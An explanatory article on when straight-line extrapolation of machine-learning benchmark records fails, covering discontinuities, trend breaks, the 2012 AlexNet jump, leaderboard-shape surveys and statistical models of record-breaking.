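# Jumps and smooth trends in machine-learning benchmark scores, and when linear extrapolation fails

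## Leaderboards, record scores and what counts as a jump

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The best score so far on a benchmark can only stay level or rise. To forecast AI progress, people often draw a straight line through past best scores and extend it a year or two. Sometimes the forecast is accurate, but sometimes a new system scores far above the line, or progress stalls and the line ends up too high. Judging how far to trust such a line requires a clear definition of "jump", because people use the word for several different events, and the same record can look enormous or unremarkable depending on how one measures it.

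Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of a benchmark: a problem that specifies what a system has to predict, a dataset with separate portions for training and testing, a metric that turns the system's answers into a score, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. A system has to name the digit in each image, and its score is its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers consider the benchmark solved. In Hardt's blunter account, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), builders may do anything they like with the training data, and the test data determine the ranking. Some benchmarks provide only test data, which the definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) allows.

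The practice owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. AI researchers had been too optimistic before. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two pioneers of the field, gave a group of students one summer to build a good part of a visual system. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, DARPA adopted what became the Common Task Framework, with narrow problems, public training data and a test on data the systems had not seen.

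A leaderboard is a public, dated list of the scores that systems have reached on a benchmark. Most visitors come for the ranking, and the *Leaderboards documentation* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes leaderboards as a way to find the best model for a given use. Forecasters care more about the dates. The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best score reported up to a given date. It holds only under stated conditions, which include the dataset, split, metric, preprocessing and resources, according to *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026). If a system beats the old record with far more computing power, its score is better, but the comparison no longer separates the effect of the method from the effect of the extra computing power.

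Suppose eight systems arrive at a new benchmark one after another and score 52, 49, 58, 55, 57, 63, 61 and 66%. The best score so far, which statisticians call the running maximum, is then 52, 52, 58, 58, 58, 63, 63 and 66%. Its graph is flat between records and vertical at each record, so it is a staircase whatever the underlying progress looks like. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) draw such graphs in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, with a dot for every result and a line for the state of the art, and many of the dots lie below the line. Records can be a small fraction of all results. For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI scored 149 models from four years on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and only 17 of them set a new high.

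Every leaderboard history therefore consists of steps. Whether it counts as smooth or jumpy depends on how big the steps are compared with the trend.

### Extending the line

Linear extrapolation means fitting a straight line, a + b × t, to past record scores and extending it. Here t is the date and b is the yearly gain. The method suits questions such as "What will the best score on benchmark X be on 31 December next year?" If the records at the end of the last four years were 40, 44, 48 and 52%, the yearly gain is 4 points and the line reaches 56% one year after the last record.

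The simplest alternative to linear extrapolation is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the current record will still stand on the date that settles the question. Here it gives 52%. A sensible forecast would be lower only if the leaderboard's maintainers might withdraw or correct an entry. The persistence forecast also has a modest advantage over short periods. Because the record doesn't change on most days, this forecast is often exactly right, while linear extrapolation almost never is.

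### Records, discontinuities and trend breaks

The three invented series below share the same first four values. They differ in what happens after year 3.

| Best score (%) at the end of year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 61 | 64 |
| Discontinuity | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| Trend break | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 60 | 68 | 76 |

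With ordinary records, the score rises every year, by 3 points in one year and 6 in another, but stays within a point of the earlier trend line. Journalists may call each record a leap, but a forecaster has no reason to revise the forecast.

A discontinuity is a single advance far above the earlier trend. For example, a score might be rising by 4 points a year, on a trend line that predicts 56% in year 4, but reach 72% that year and then resume its old pace. The line's forecast for year 4 is 16 points too low, but moving the line up by 16 points gives correct forecasts for years 5 and 6.

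A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In the trend-break series, the yearly gain doubles from 4 points to 8. This is easy to miss at first, because the score of 60% in year 4 could be a good year on the old trend. A forecast that extends the old line is 4 points too low in year 4, 8 in year 5 and 12 in year 6. By year 6 the last two series have similar scores, 80% and 76%, but their forecasts for year 8 should be very different. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses "discontinuous" for both a step in capability and a step in its rate of change.

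Jumps and changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 38 technological trends, from ship sizes to superconductors, that were examined by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and prospects of AI. Fifteen had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the group had picked trends it suspected of containing jumps. Still, it gives some reason to expect further fast progress after a big jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a recent example from AI. It compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with earlier kinds, and on three of four measures it finds both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times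 as steep.

Trend breaks are hard to date even with hindsight. The best-fitting pair of lines for the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 8.3 points per year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points per year after that. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

### Measuring a discontinuity in years

A step of 16 points above the line means little until one knows how fast the score was rising before. The usual measure divides one by the other:

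size in years = (new record − score the old trend predicted for that date) ÷ old yearly gain

For the second series in the table this gives (72 − 56) ÷ 4 = 4 years. The record came four years early.

The measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), though the calculation there is slightly different and gives the same number. Suppose the last figure, from five years ago, was 600 units, the pace was 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old pace. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example. The longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which is a discontinuity of about 130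 years after subtracting the two that had passed.

AI Impacts (2019) points out that subtracting the elapsed time gives a discontinuity of zero when nothing happens for a century and then a century's expected progress arrives at once. Likewise, a benchmark score that stays flat for three years and then gains three years' worth of expected points in a day shows no discontinuity. Forecasts from the trend line for dates in the flat stretch would still have been wrong, so extrapolation can fail in some years even when the history contains no discontinuities.

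AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. These thresholds suit bridge lengths better than benchmark scores. In the invented series, a 10-year discontinuity in year 4 would require a score of 96%, and a 100-year one is impossible because the scale ends at 100. AI Impacts puts even AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, at under 10 years. A two-year discontinuity is enough to make a forecast for the end of next year seriously wrong.

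### How the answer depends on the method

Using the formula requires judgment, because people have to choose the old trend. For example, a hard benchmark might have year-end records of 5, 6, 7, 8, 14 and 20% in years 0 to 5, then 36% in year 6. The table follows AI Impacts in using the average yearly gain between the first and last points of the chosen period.

| How one measures | Old yearly gain | Predicted score for year 6 | Size of the discontinuity |
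|---|---|---|---|
| Score, trend since year 0 | 3 points | 23% | 4.3 years |
| Score, trend since year 3 | 6 points | 26% | 1.7 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate, trend since year 0 | errors fall by 3.4% | 22.7% | 5.5 years |
| Log-odds, trend since year 0 | 0.31 units | 25.5% | 1.6 years |
| Score, with data for years 0, 3 and 6 only | 1 point | 11% | 25 years |

The top two rows differ because the fits use different windows. Progress sped up after year 3, so a line fitted only to the recent scores predicts a higher score for year 6, which makes the actual score less surprising. A shorter window can also make jumps look larger. Land speed records show no discontinuity of more than 10 years against a single line through all of them, but when AI Impacts split the history into several shorter lines, discontinuities of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years appeared. There is no rule for choosing the window.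 The AI Impacts researchers reassessed the shape, slope and relevant period of each trend at each data point, using only the curve so far. The result also depends on which systems the fit includes. According to Epoch AI, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Switching from score to error rate does not change the size of the discontinuity. The error rate is 100% minus the score, so its graph is the same line upside down and the discontinuity is still 4.3 years. Switching to a nonlinear scale does change it. On a logarithmic scale of error, where equal steps are equal percentage cuts in mistakes, the record looks larger. On a log-odds scale, which stretches values near 0 and near 100%, it looks smaller, and measured against the trend since year 3 it is only half a year. Historical data are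 also sensitive to the assumed curve. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Grace notes that the naval data behind that figure fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises without limit as it approaches a fixed date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

Measuring jumps in years makes benchmarks with different units comparable, such as one scored in percentage points and one in rating points. But equal steps on a scale still may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small rise in score may accompany a very large gain in capability, or the reverse. A discontinuity in the score is therefore not enough to show a discontinuity in capability.

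Spacing has the largest effect in the table. If the forecaster has a figure only every third year, they miss the faster progress of years 4 and 5, and the record appears 25 years early. More frequent data make the jumps smaller. Suppose two further records of 25% and 31% came four and eight months into year 6. Measured against the trend since year 0, updated at each record, the single discontinuity of 4.3 years becomes three steps of 1.3, 1.3 and 0.8 years. AI Impacts had trouble with sparse data in its count of books produced in Western Europe, where data points were fifty or a hundred years apart. Grace says that a somewhat noisy trend observed once a century will sometimes be a century ahead of its curve.

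Leaderboards have gaps of this kind. Ott and colleagues found that only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks they collected had results from three or more dates. Leaderboards can also omit results. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that an automated search of papers found recent results missing from an established, manually maintained leaderboard. When a record score is missing, two increases appear as one larger increase.

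A change in how often a laboratory releases systems can also look like a trend break. If a laboratory's systems improve steadily by 4 points a year and it publishes once a year, the public record trails its best system by 2 points on average. If it switches to publishing every three months, the average gap falls to half a point, and the record seems to rise faster during the switch even though the systems are improving at the same rate. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI guarded against this by preparing the data in four ways, one of which draws sloping lines between successive records instead of flat steps. The main conclusions held in all four.

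Korzekwa describes a case where hindsight changes the size of a jump. Steamships kept cutting the time of an Atlantic crossing, and when aeroplanes arrived it was unclear whether that progress was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed it to be linear, which puts the first transatlantic flight about 500 years ahead of the ships' trend. A forecaster of the time might reasonably have seen an exponential trend and been wrong by much less. A historian can use the later voyages, but a test of how well a line would have predicted a benchmark should fit only scores from before the forecast date.

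The size of a discontinuity also doesn't show how well the old trend was known. Many lines can fit six scattered points, and a record far above one line may be close to another. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and called those that did robust. Of the 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in its data, 20 were robust.

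## How often benchmark records have jumped

About one leaderboard history in five has a long flat stretch followed by a burst of improvement, according to the largest survey of how record scores change over time. Ott and colleagues took 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks from Papers with Code, a community website that collected results from machine-learning papers. Most had too few results to show a shape, so the researchers kept only histories with at least five record scores over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks (17%) and 1,079 histories, because some benchmarks have several metrics, each with its own history.

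| Closest shape | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

They give ImageNet as an example of continuous growth, UCF101 (recognising human actions in video clips) as an example of early saturation, and PROTEINS (classifying protein structures) as an example of a burst. A straight line fitted partway through a benchmark's history works for continuous growth, but it ends up too high after early saturation and too low when a burst follows. Such a line would probably have been wrong at some point in the 57% of histories outside the continuous-growth group, though not always by much.

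### Sorting the curves

Leaderboard histories differ in length, units and starting score. To compare them, Ott and colleagues assigned each day the record that stood at the time, rescaled each history's scores to run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and stretched or compressed every history to the same length. For metrics where lower is better, such as error rates, they first flipped the curve.

Ott and colleagues then grouped the histories with a self-organising map, a simple type of neural network. The map contains three model curves, which start out random. At each step, the algorithm picks a history, finds the closest model curve and moves that curve towards the history by at most a tenth of the difference. After 50,000 steps, each model curve looks like an average of the histories around it, and each history belongs to the group of its closest model curve. The algorithm can also move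 neighbouring model curves, but Ott and colleagues chose such a narrow setting that the standard formula moves a neighbour less than 1% as far, so in effect they sorted the histories around three averages.

Researchers choose the number of groups before running the algorithm, and with five groups instead of three the share of bursts would probably have been different. Bursts also have no minimum size, because the algorithm puts a history in the burst group if its curve is closer to that group's average than to the other two, even if it isn't very close to any of them.

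To measure single steps, Ott and colleagues used a quantity they call relative improvement:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (last record − first record)

The invented benchmark with a discontinuity had records of 40, 44, 48, 52, 72, 76 and 80%, a total gain of 40 points. The 20-point step in year 4 was half of that gain, so its relative improvement is 0.5. Every other step was 4 points, a relative improvement of 0.1.

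A forecaster could not have calculated this at the time, because the formula uses the last record. At the end of year 3 the last record was 52%, and each of the three steps had a relative improvement of 0.33. The grouping of curves has the same weakness, since the rescaling also uses the final score. If the data stop at the end of year 4, the invented series rises slowly and then jumps steeply at the end. Its rescaled curve is then closer to the ideal burst that Ott and colleagues drew for comparison than to the straight line they drew for steady growth. With two more years of ordinary progress, it is closer to the straight line, so a benchmark can leave the burst group just because people kept working on it.

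Rescaling also removes the size of a jump. Records of 95.0, 95.2 and 96.0%, set a year apart, have the same shape after rescaling as records of 20, 32 and 80%. But a line through the first two scores, extended to the third year, would be 0.6 points too low for the first series and 36 points too low for the second.

### From shapes to a base rate

The 22% is a share of whole histories, so the chance of a burst in any one year must be lower. For example, if the average history lasted four years and each burst fell within one of them, the chance would be about 6% a year. That rate applies only to this group, though. Histories of continuous growth also contain steps, some of which may be big enough to spoil a forecast. The survey also left out benchmarks with fewer than five records, and for many of those the best forecast would have been no change.

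Bursts on different benchmarks don't happen independently. Ott and colleagues found that large relative improvements in language processing clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, while computer vision showed no simple pattern. They suggest that methods spread from one task to another, as when researchers applied image-recognition networks to text. Someone forecasting scores on ten language benchmarks in 2018 might have guessed too low on several at once.

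Missing results are a bigger problem. To see how complete Papers with Code was, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen of those reported a new record, which suggests about 291 papers with records in the whole collection. Papers with Code had 95, or roughly a third. This estimate is based on only 14 papers, and a standard 95% interval for the share reporting records implies coverage of about 20% to 54%. Even at 54%, many of the steps in the survey probably combine several smaller ones, so the true share of bursts could be lower than 22%.

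*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* warns that an automated leaderboard may merge results from different test procedures, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable. This matters more for records than for averages, because a single score that is too high due to an easier test creates a jump and then hides every later genuine record below it, making the curve look flat.

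Papers can also understate the earlier record. In the same collection of graph-learning results, many papers compared new methods with poor versions of old ones. For example, in 57.3% of the papers with results on the Cornell dataset, the best known score for a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, was higher than that of every other type of method in the paper. If a leaderboard takes its old scores from papers like these, a new method will seem to raise the record by more than it did.

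### Newer data

The scores in the survey run from 2008 to mid-2021, before today's large language models and the benchmarks written to test them. Repeating the survey with recent results would be difficult because Meta shut down Papers with Code in July 2025, and the old address began redirecting to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, according to *Papers with Code* (2026) by Codesota, a site intended as a replacement. Coursera's *papers with code* describes two frozen archives that still hold the evaluation tables, with no results added since the closure. However, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables among the information that nobody can fully recover.

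Hugging Face announced that it would continue the project on its own platform. Papers with Code took results from any platform, but Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its site and compatible with its evaluation software, so records set by private models would be missing. In May 2026 a Hugging Face engineer launched a revival of the old website. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that the site had about 3,000 evaluations after a week, starting with models from one of Hugging Face's own software libraries. That is too few for a new survey of curve shapes.

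The most relevant recent study, Yin and Wang's *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), analysed old Papers with Code data on 10,439 algorithms across 385 AI tasks, along with eight other collections ranging from superconductors to Formula 1 lap speeds. It examined when records occur, but not how large they are. It measured time in attempts, so a "long wait" means many failed attempts, not necessarily many months.

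In all nine collections, records came in clusters separated by long gaps, and the longer a record had stood, the longer it was likely to last. A persistence forecast should therefore look better after a long flat stretch, while a line through the old records keeps rising. The clusters also make long forecasts worse. If records came independently, the differences between tasks in the number of records would grow no faster than the square root of the average number, but Yin and Wang found that they grew roughly in proportion to the average itself. Some tasks get an early run of records and pull far ahead of others that started the same way.

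Yin and Wang's explanation is that researchers sometimes try a completely new approach and otherwise make small improvements to the best existing one. A new record gives everyone something to improve, so more records follow. They tested this on programming contests where participants could see each other's solutions only some of the time. Periods when solutions were visible produced about 2.3 times as many records as equally long periods when they were hidden. Yin and Wang expect AI to behave similarly, with progress depending more on rare leaps where laboratories keep their best methods secret. If they are right, bursts could be more common on today's benchmarks than in the survey, which relied on published papers. This is fairly speculative, because the evidence comes from contests that lasted days.

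Progress in electronic components is similarly concentrated. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found that 49 of 63 episodes of substantial improvement lasted a single year. They also found that the first year supplied an average of 79% of the gain over three years, but they counted only three-year periods that began with a large advance.

### AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

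The most famous jump in machine learning, in the annual ImageNet contest, equalled about three years of earlier progress. From 2010 to 2017, teams in the contest trained their systems on about 1.2 million images from 1,000 categories, then used them to label a separate set of test images. Each test image had one official label, but a photo labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. As *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains, a system could therefore give five labels per image and was counted as right if one of them matched.

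The 2010 winner of the ImageNet competition had an error rate of 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the 2011 winner had 25.8%. Both relied on hand-designed image features. AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters, learned its features from the training images and won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%.

The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in a year, and extending that trend in a straight line gives 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7 points lower than that, equal to about 2.9 years of progress at the earlier rate (7 ÷ 2.4). The table shows the same calculation for the two other scales in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

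| Scale | Change from 2010 to 2011 | Predicted error for 2012 | Size of the discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | down 2.4 points | 23.4% | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | errors down 8.5% | 23.6% | 4.1 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | up 9.3% | 23.8% | 5.7 years |

AI Impacts gives 3, 4 and 6 years, using three different scales. It considers the last two scales more plausible, because reducing an error rate from 50% to 49% is probably easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%.

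AlexNet falls short of ten years partly because an error rate cannot go below zero. A system that labelled every image correctly would have been 23.4 points ahead of the line, or 9.75 years, so no result in 2012 could have been a ten-year discontinuity in the error rate. On the logarithmic scale a ten-year discontinuity was possible, but it would have required an error rate of about 9.7%. The contest was also new and the winning score was improving quickly, so a year of progress at the earlier pace covered many points. If the winners had been improving by half a point a year, AlexNet's 16.4% error rate would have been almost 18 years early.

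Much of AlexNet's fame also comes from the faster progress that followed it. The 2014 winner had an error rate of 6.7%, while extending the old trend line gives 18.6%. Errors fell by about 36% a year between 2012 and 2014, compared with 8.5% between 2010 and 2011. In 2015 the winner reached 3.57%, below the roughly 5% of a trained human. AlexNet therefore marked both a discontinuity and the start of a faster trend, and the figure of 2.9 years measures only the discontinuity.

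### A trend with two points

AI Impacts needs at least two earlier contests to calculate a discontinuity, and here it had only two. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it can't show how far scores usually vary from the trend. It is also very sensitive to each score. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been one point lower, at 27.2%, the earlier pace of improvement would have been 1.4 points a year and AlexNet would have been 5.7 years early. If it had been one point higher, AlexNet would have been only 1.8 years early. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". Training data makes a smaller difference. A version of AlexNet trained with extra images reached an error rate of 15.3%, which is 3.4 years ahead of the line.

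Even a record 2.9 years ahead of the line is a large miss for a one-year forecast. The line predicted a gain of 2.4 points for 2012, but the actual gain was 9.4, almost four times as much. For any benchmark whose record is a year old, a new record three years ahead of the line means a gain of four times the forecast, because it includes the expected year of progress plus three more.

The persistence forecast would have done even worse in 2012, with an error of 9.4 points. But that result depended on a single team. Every other team got at least 25% of the images wrong, so without AlexNet the record would have stayed between 25% and 25.8%. Persistence would then have been almost exactly right, and the linear forecast would have been too optimistic by at least 1.6 points. The linear forecast fell between the two outcomes, so it was wrong either way, which is a common problem when a new method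 might or might not arrive in time.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts was looking for much larger jumps than AlexNet. Across its 38 trends, Grace reports ten events that each clearly produced more than 100 years of progress at the earlier pace, and five more that clearly produced between 10 and 100 years. Two extreme cases are the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

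Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one clear jump worth more than a century of progress. Each trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, and the jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. But they accounted for 14% of all progress on average, so a forecaster who ignored them would usually be right but would occasionally miss a large part of the progress.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on social media, offering a cash reward and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. The researchers wanted to know how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, and they call their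 result a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are.

A less selective count gives a lower rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities. Twelve of them, or 24%, seemed to have had a big discontinuity. The author guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. The estimate is rough because it relies on one person's judgement after reading mostly Wikipedia articles. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies, which allows a partial check. Seven of the eight were on the list as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three.

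It is unclear how well any of these rates apply to benchmarks. Grace found 4.6 discontinuities per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships, compared with 0.7 in other measures. Many teams compete directly to raise benchmark scores, whereas a ship's size is often a side effect of what its owner wants. This competition might make benchmark trends smoother, but Grace lists the effect of such effort as an open question.

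Besides the ImageNet contest, the only AI trend was the rating of the best chess program, which also had no ten-year discontinuity. Grace describes it as so smooth that one point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. Even so, a one-year forecast from the old trend would have been far too low for 2008.

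## A statistical model of record-breaking scores

A forecaster can use past jumps to estimate roughly how often leaderboards jump. With a model of how records arise, the forecaster can also estimate how long the next record will take and how large it will be.

The simplest model treats each new system's score as an independent random draw from a fixed distribution, with attempts arriving at a constant rate. Systems don't get better over time in this model, so the record rises only because more attempts bring more chances of a high score.

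In this model, each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the nth attempt is a record with probability 1/n. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that this holds for any distribution of scores. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58, if the first attempt counts as a record. Ten attempts give 2.9 records on average, 100 give 5.2 and 1,000 give 7.5.

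### Waits between records

Suppose that one attempt in ten beats the current record. The next record then takes ten attempts on average. That new record is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top 10% of attempts, so on average only 5% of attempts beat it, and the record after that takes about 20 attempts.

Waits typically grow faster than the doubling this example suggests. Each new record shrinks the share of attempts that can beat the record, multiplying it by a random number between 0 and 1. That number averages 1/2, but because the shares multiply, their long-run decline depends on the average of its natural logarithm, which is −1. The waits therefore grow by a factor of about e, or 2.72, with each record. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) prove this in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*.

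Individual waits vary widely. After n attempts, the chance that the record stands for at least another k attempts is n/(n + k). After 100 attempts, the record has a 50% chance of standing for the next 100 and a 10% chance of standing for the next 900. Very long waits are common enough to make the average wait infinite, so Krug concludes that in this sense records are predictable only with hindsight.

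Random draws from a fixed distribution can by themselves produce a flat stretch followed by a sudden record, so this pattern is weak evidence of a breakthrough. *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* compares the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

However, the constant-rate model clearly does not fit leaderboard data. The longest history that Erdil and Sevilla collected from Papers with Code has 13 improvements. If the first wait had lasted a day and each later wait had been e times longer, the thirteenth would have lasted about 450 years. Erdil and Sevilla found that the time between records stays constant or grows slowly, and they thought this so obvious from the graphs that they didn't run a statistical test.

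Recent waits have been shorter. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If waits grew by a factor of e, GPT-4's successor would typically have led for almost three years.

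### When the number of attempts grows

One way to fix the model is to let the number of attempts vary from year to year. The chance of a new record in a given year is then the number of attempts that year divided by the total number so far. For example, if researchers make 10, 20, 40 and 80 attempts in four successive years, the chance of a record in the fourth year is 80/150, or 53%. If the number of attempts keeps doubling, the chance approaches 50% a year, and the waits between records stop growing.

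More generally, if the number of attempts is multiplied by *a* each year, the chance of a record approaches (*a* − 1)/*a*. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) traces this result to Yang's 1975 model of sports records. Yang estimated that the population of potential Olympic athletes grew by about 8% between Games. Krug reports Yang's conclusion that this growth was too slow to explain how often Olympic records were broken, since it implies only about a 7% chance of a record in an event at each Games.

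The number of AI systems has grown much faster than that, so the explanation sounds plausible for benchmarks. But Erdil and Sevilla object that anyone who can choose both the distribution of scores and the number of attempts can reproduce any sequence of records. Such a flexible model is of little use for predicting the next record. They also discuss a version by the economist Charles Jones, in which researchers combine known ideas. N ideas have 2^N combinations, so each new idea doubles the number of potential attempts. The wait between records is then roughly constant, but this version is hard to check because no leaderboard lists those attempts.

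Yin and Wang avoided this problem by counting attempts instead of months. In all nine of their collections, the number of records after n attempts grew faster than ln n but more slowly than n. The fixed distribution therefore predicts too few records, whatever the rate of attempts.

The AI data might exaggerate this pattern. Researchers probably don't publish many methods that fall far short of the record, so Papers with Code is likely to be missing failed attempts. The same pattern appeared in data from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Missing attempts matter less there because the data cover 5.8 million submissions, not just published papers.

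### Better attempts

In a more realistic model, the attempts improve over time. In one version that Krug reviews, the average score rises by a fixed amount c with each attempt, and the random variation around the average stays the same. The chance of a record then settles at a constant. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this constant is 1 − e^(−c/b), where b measures the spread of the scores. About 10% of attempts set records if the average rises by a tenth of b each time, and about 63% do if it rises by b.

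This version errs in the opposite direction, predicting that records keep arriving at a constant rate per attempt, while Yin and Wang found that the rate falls slowly. Alternatively, the average score could stay the same while the scores become more spread out. That also produces extra records, but in Krug's simulations these were more evenly spaced than they would be by chance, whereas real records come in clusters.

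Yin and Wang's model, which mixes new approaches with small improvements, does produce clusters of records. Each solution has many components, each with its own score. With a fixed probability, a researcher tries a completely new approach by replacing every component at random. Otherwise the researcher keeps the best solution and tries random replacements for one component until the overall score improves, then moves on to the next component. The first replacements tried for a component that nobody has worked on are quite likely to help, so one record makes another more likely soon after. The expected number of records grows roughly as n/ln n for almost any mix of the two kinds of attempt, which is between the growth rates in the two simpler models.

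The model also predicts who will set the next record. If contestants hide their solutions, only the current record holder can build directly on the best one. In closed data-science contests, Yin and Wang found that record holders kept breaking the record at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chance per attempt fell roughly as 1/n. If AI companies behave like these contestants, the company at the top of a leaderboard may be the most likely to set the next record.

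### The size of the next step

Erdil and Sevilla first studied how large the next record will be in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunning has much longer histories than machine learning. Their 25 categories contained 1,731 world records, and the average improvement shrank in a regular way as the number of previous records grew.

They then applied a similar model to machine learning, using 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks from Papers with Code, with data up to November 2021. They included only metrics with a range of 0 to 100%, converted them to error rates, and measured each improvement in log-odds, so that steps near the ends of the scale count for more. The model is

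log(size of improvement) = a + b × log(record number) + noise

The record number is 1 for the first improvement on a benchmark, 2 for the second and so on. The value of a differs between benchmarks, because some improve in larger steps than others, but b is the same for all. Fitting the benchmarks together let Erdil and Sevilla estimate how fast the steps shrink, even though most benchmarks had only a few records.

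They estimated b at −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.46. The fourth improvement is therefore a bit less than half the size of the first. The average a was −1.545, so a typical first improvement is 0.21 log-odds units, enough to raise a score from 50% to 55%. A typical tenth improvement would raise it from 50% to 51.4%.

The noise is large, with a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so a step is often almost three times the median size or only a third of it. A 95% range runs from about one-seventh to seven times the median.

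To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla left out the final improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size from the earlier ones.

| Forecast | Average error | Error with more weight on large misses |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Steps shrink exponentially | 10.8% | 17.3% |
| Steps shrink as a power of the record number | 10.6% | 16.9% |

Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* found that the power-law model reduced the average error by 37% compared with the forecast of no improvement. The paper compares forecasts by relative error, so the 37% is presumably not a difference in benchmark points. The power-law model barely beat the exponential version, and the paper acknowledges that there was too little data to establish a power law for machine learning. The evidence that steps get smaller is much stronger than the evidence for the exact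 pattern they follow.

### Young benchmarks jump more

Erdil and Sevilla illustrate the model with a benchmark whose first improvement was 1 log-odds unit, enough to raise a score from 50% to 73%. They round b to −0.5 and the standard deviation of the noise to 1. The first improvement in their example is almost five times the typical one, so the table also shows the results for a typical benchmark with the fitted values.

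| Improvement | Median step, fast benchmark | Chance of 1 unit or more | Median step, typical benchmark | Chance of 1 unit or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 50% | 0.21 | 8% |
| 4th | 0.5 | 24% | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| 13th | 0.28 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 55th | 0.135 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02% |

The 24% is calculated from the median fourth step, which is 4^(−0.5) = 0.5. A step of 1 is twice as large, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so on a log scale it lies 0.69 standard deviations above the median. A normally distributed variable exceeds that value 24% of the time. By the 55th improvement, the median is 0.135, a step of 1 is two standard deviations above it, and the chance is about 2%.

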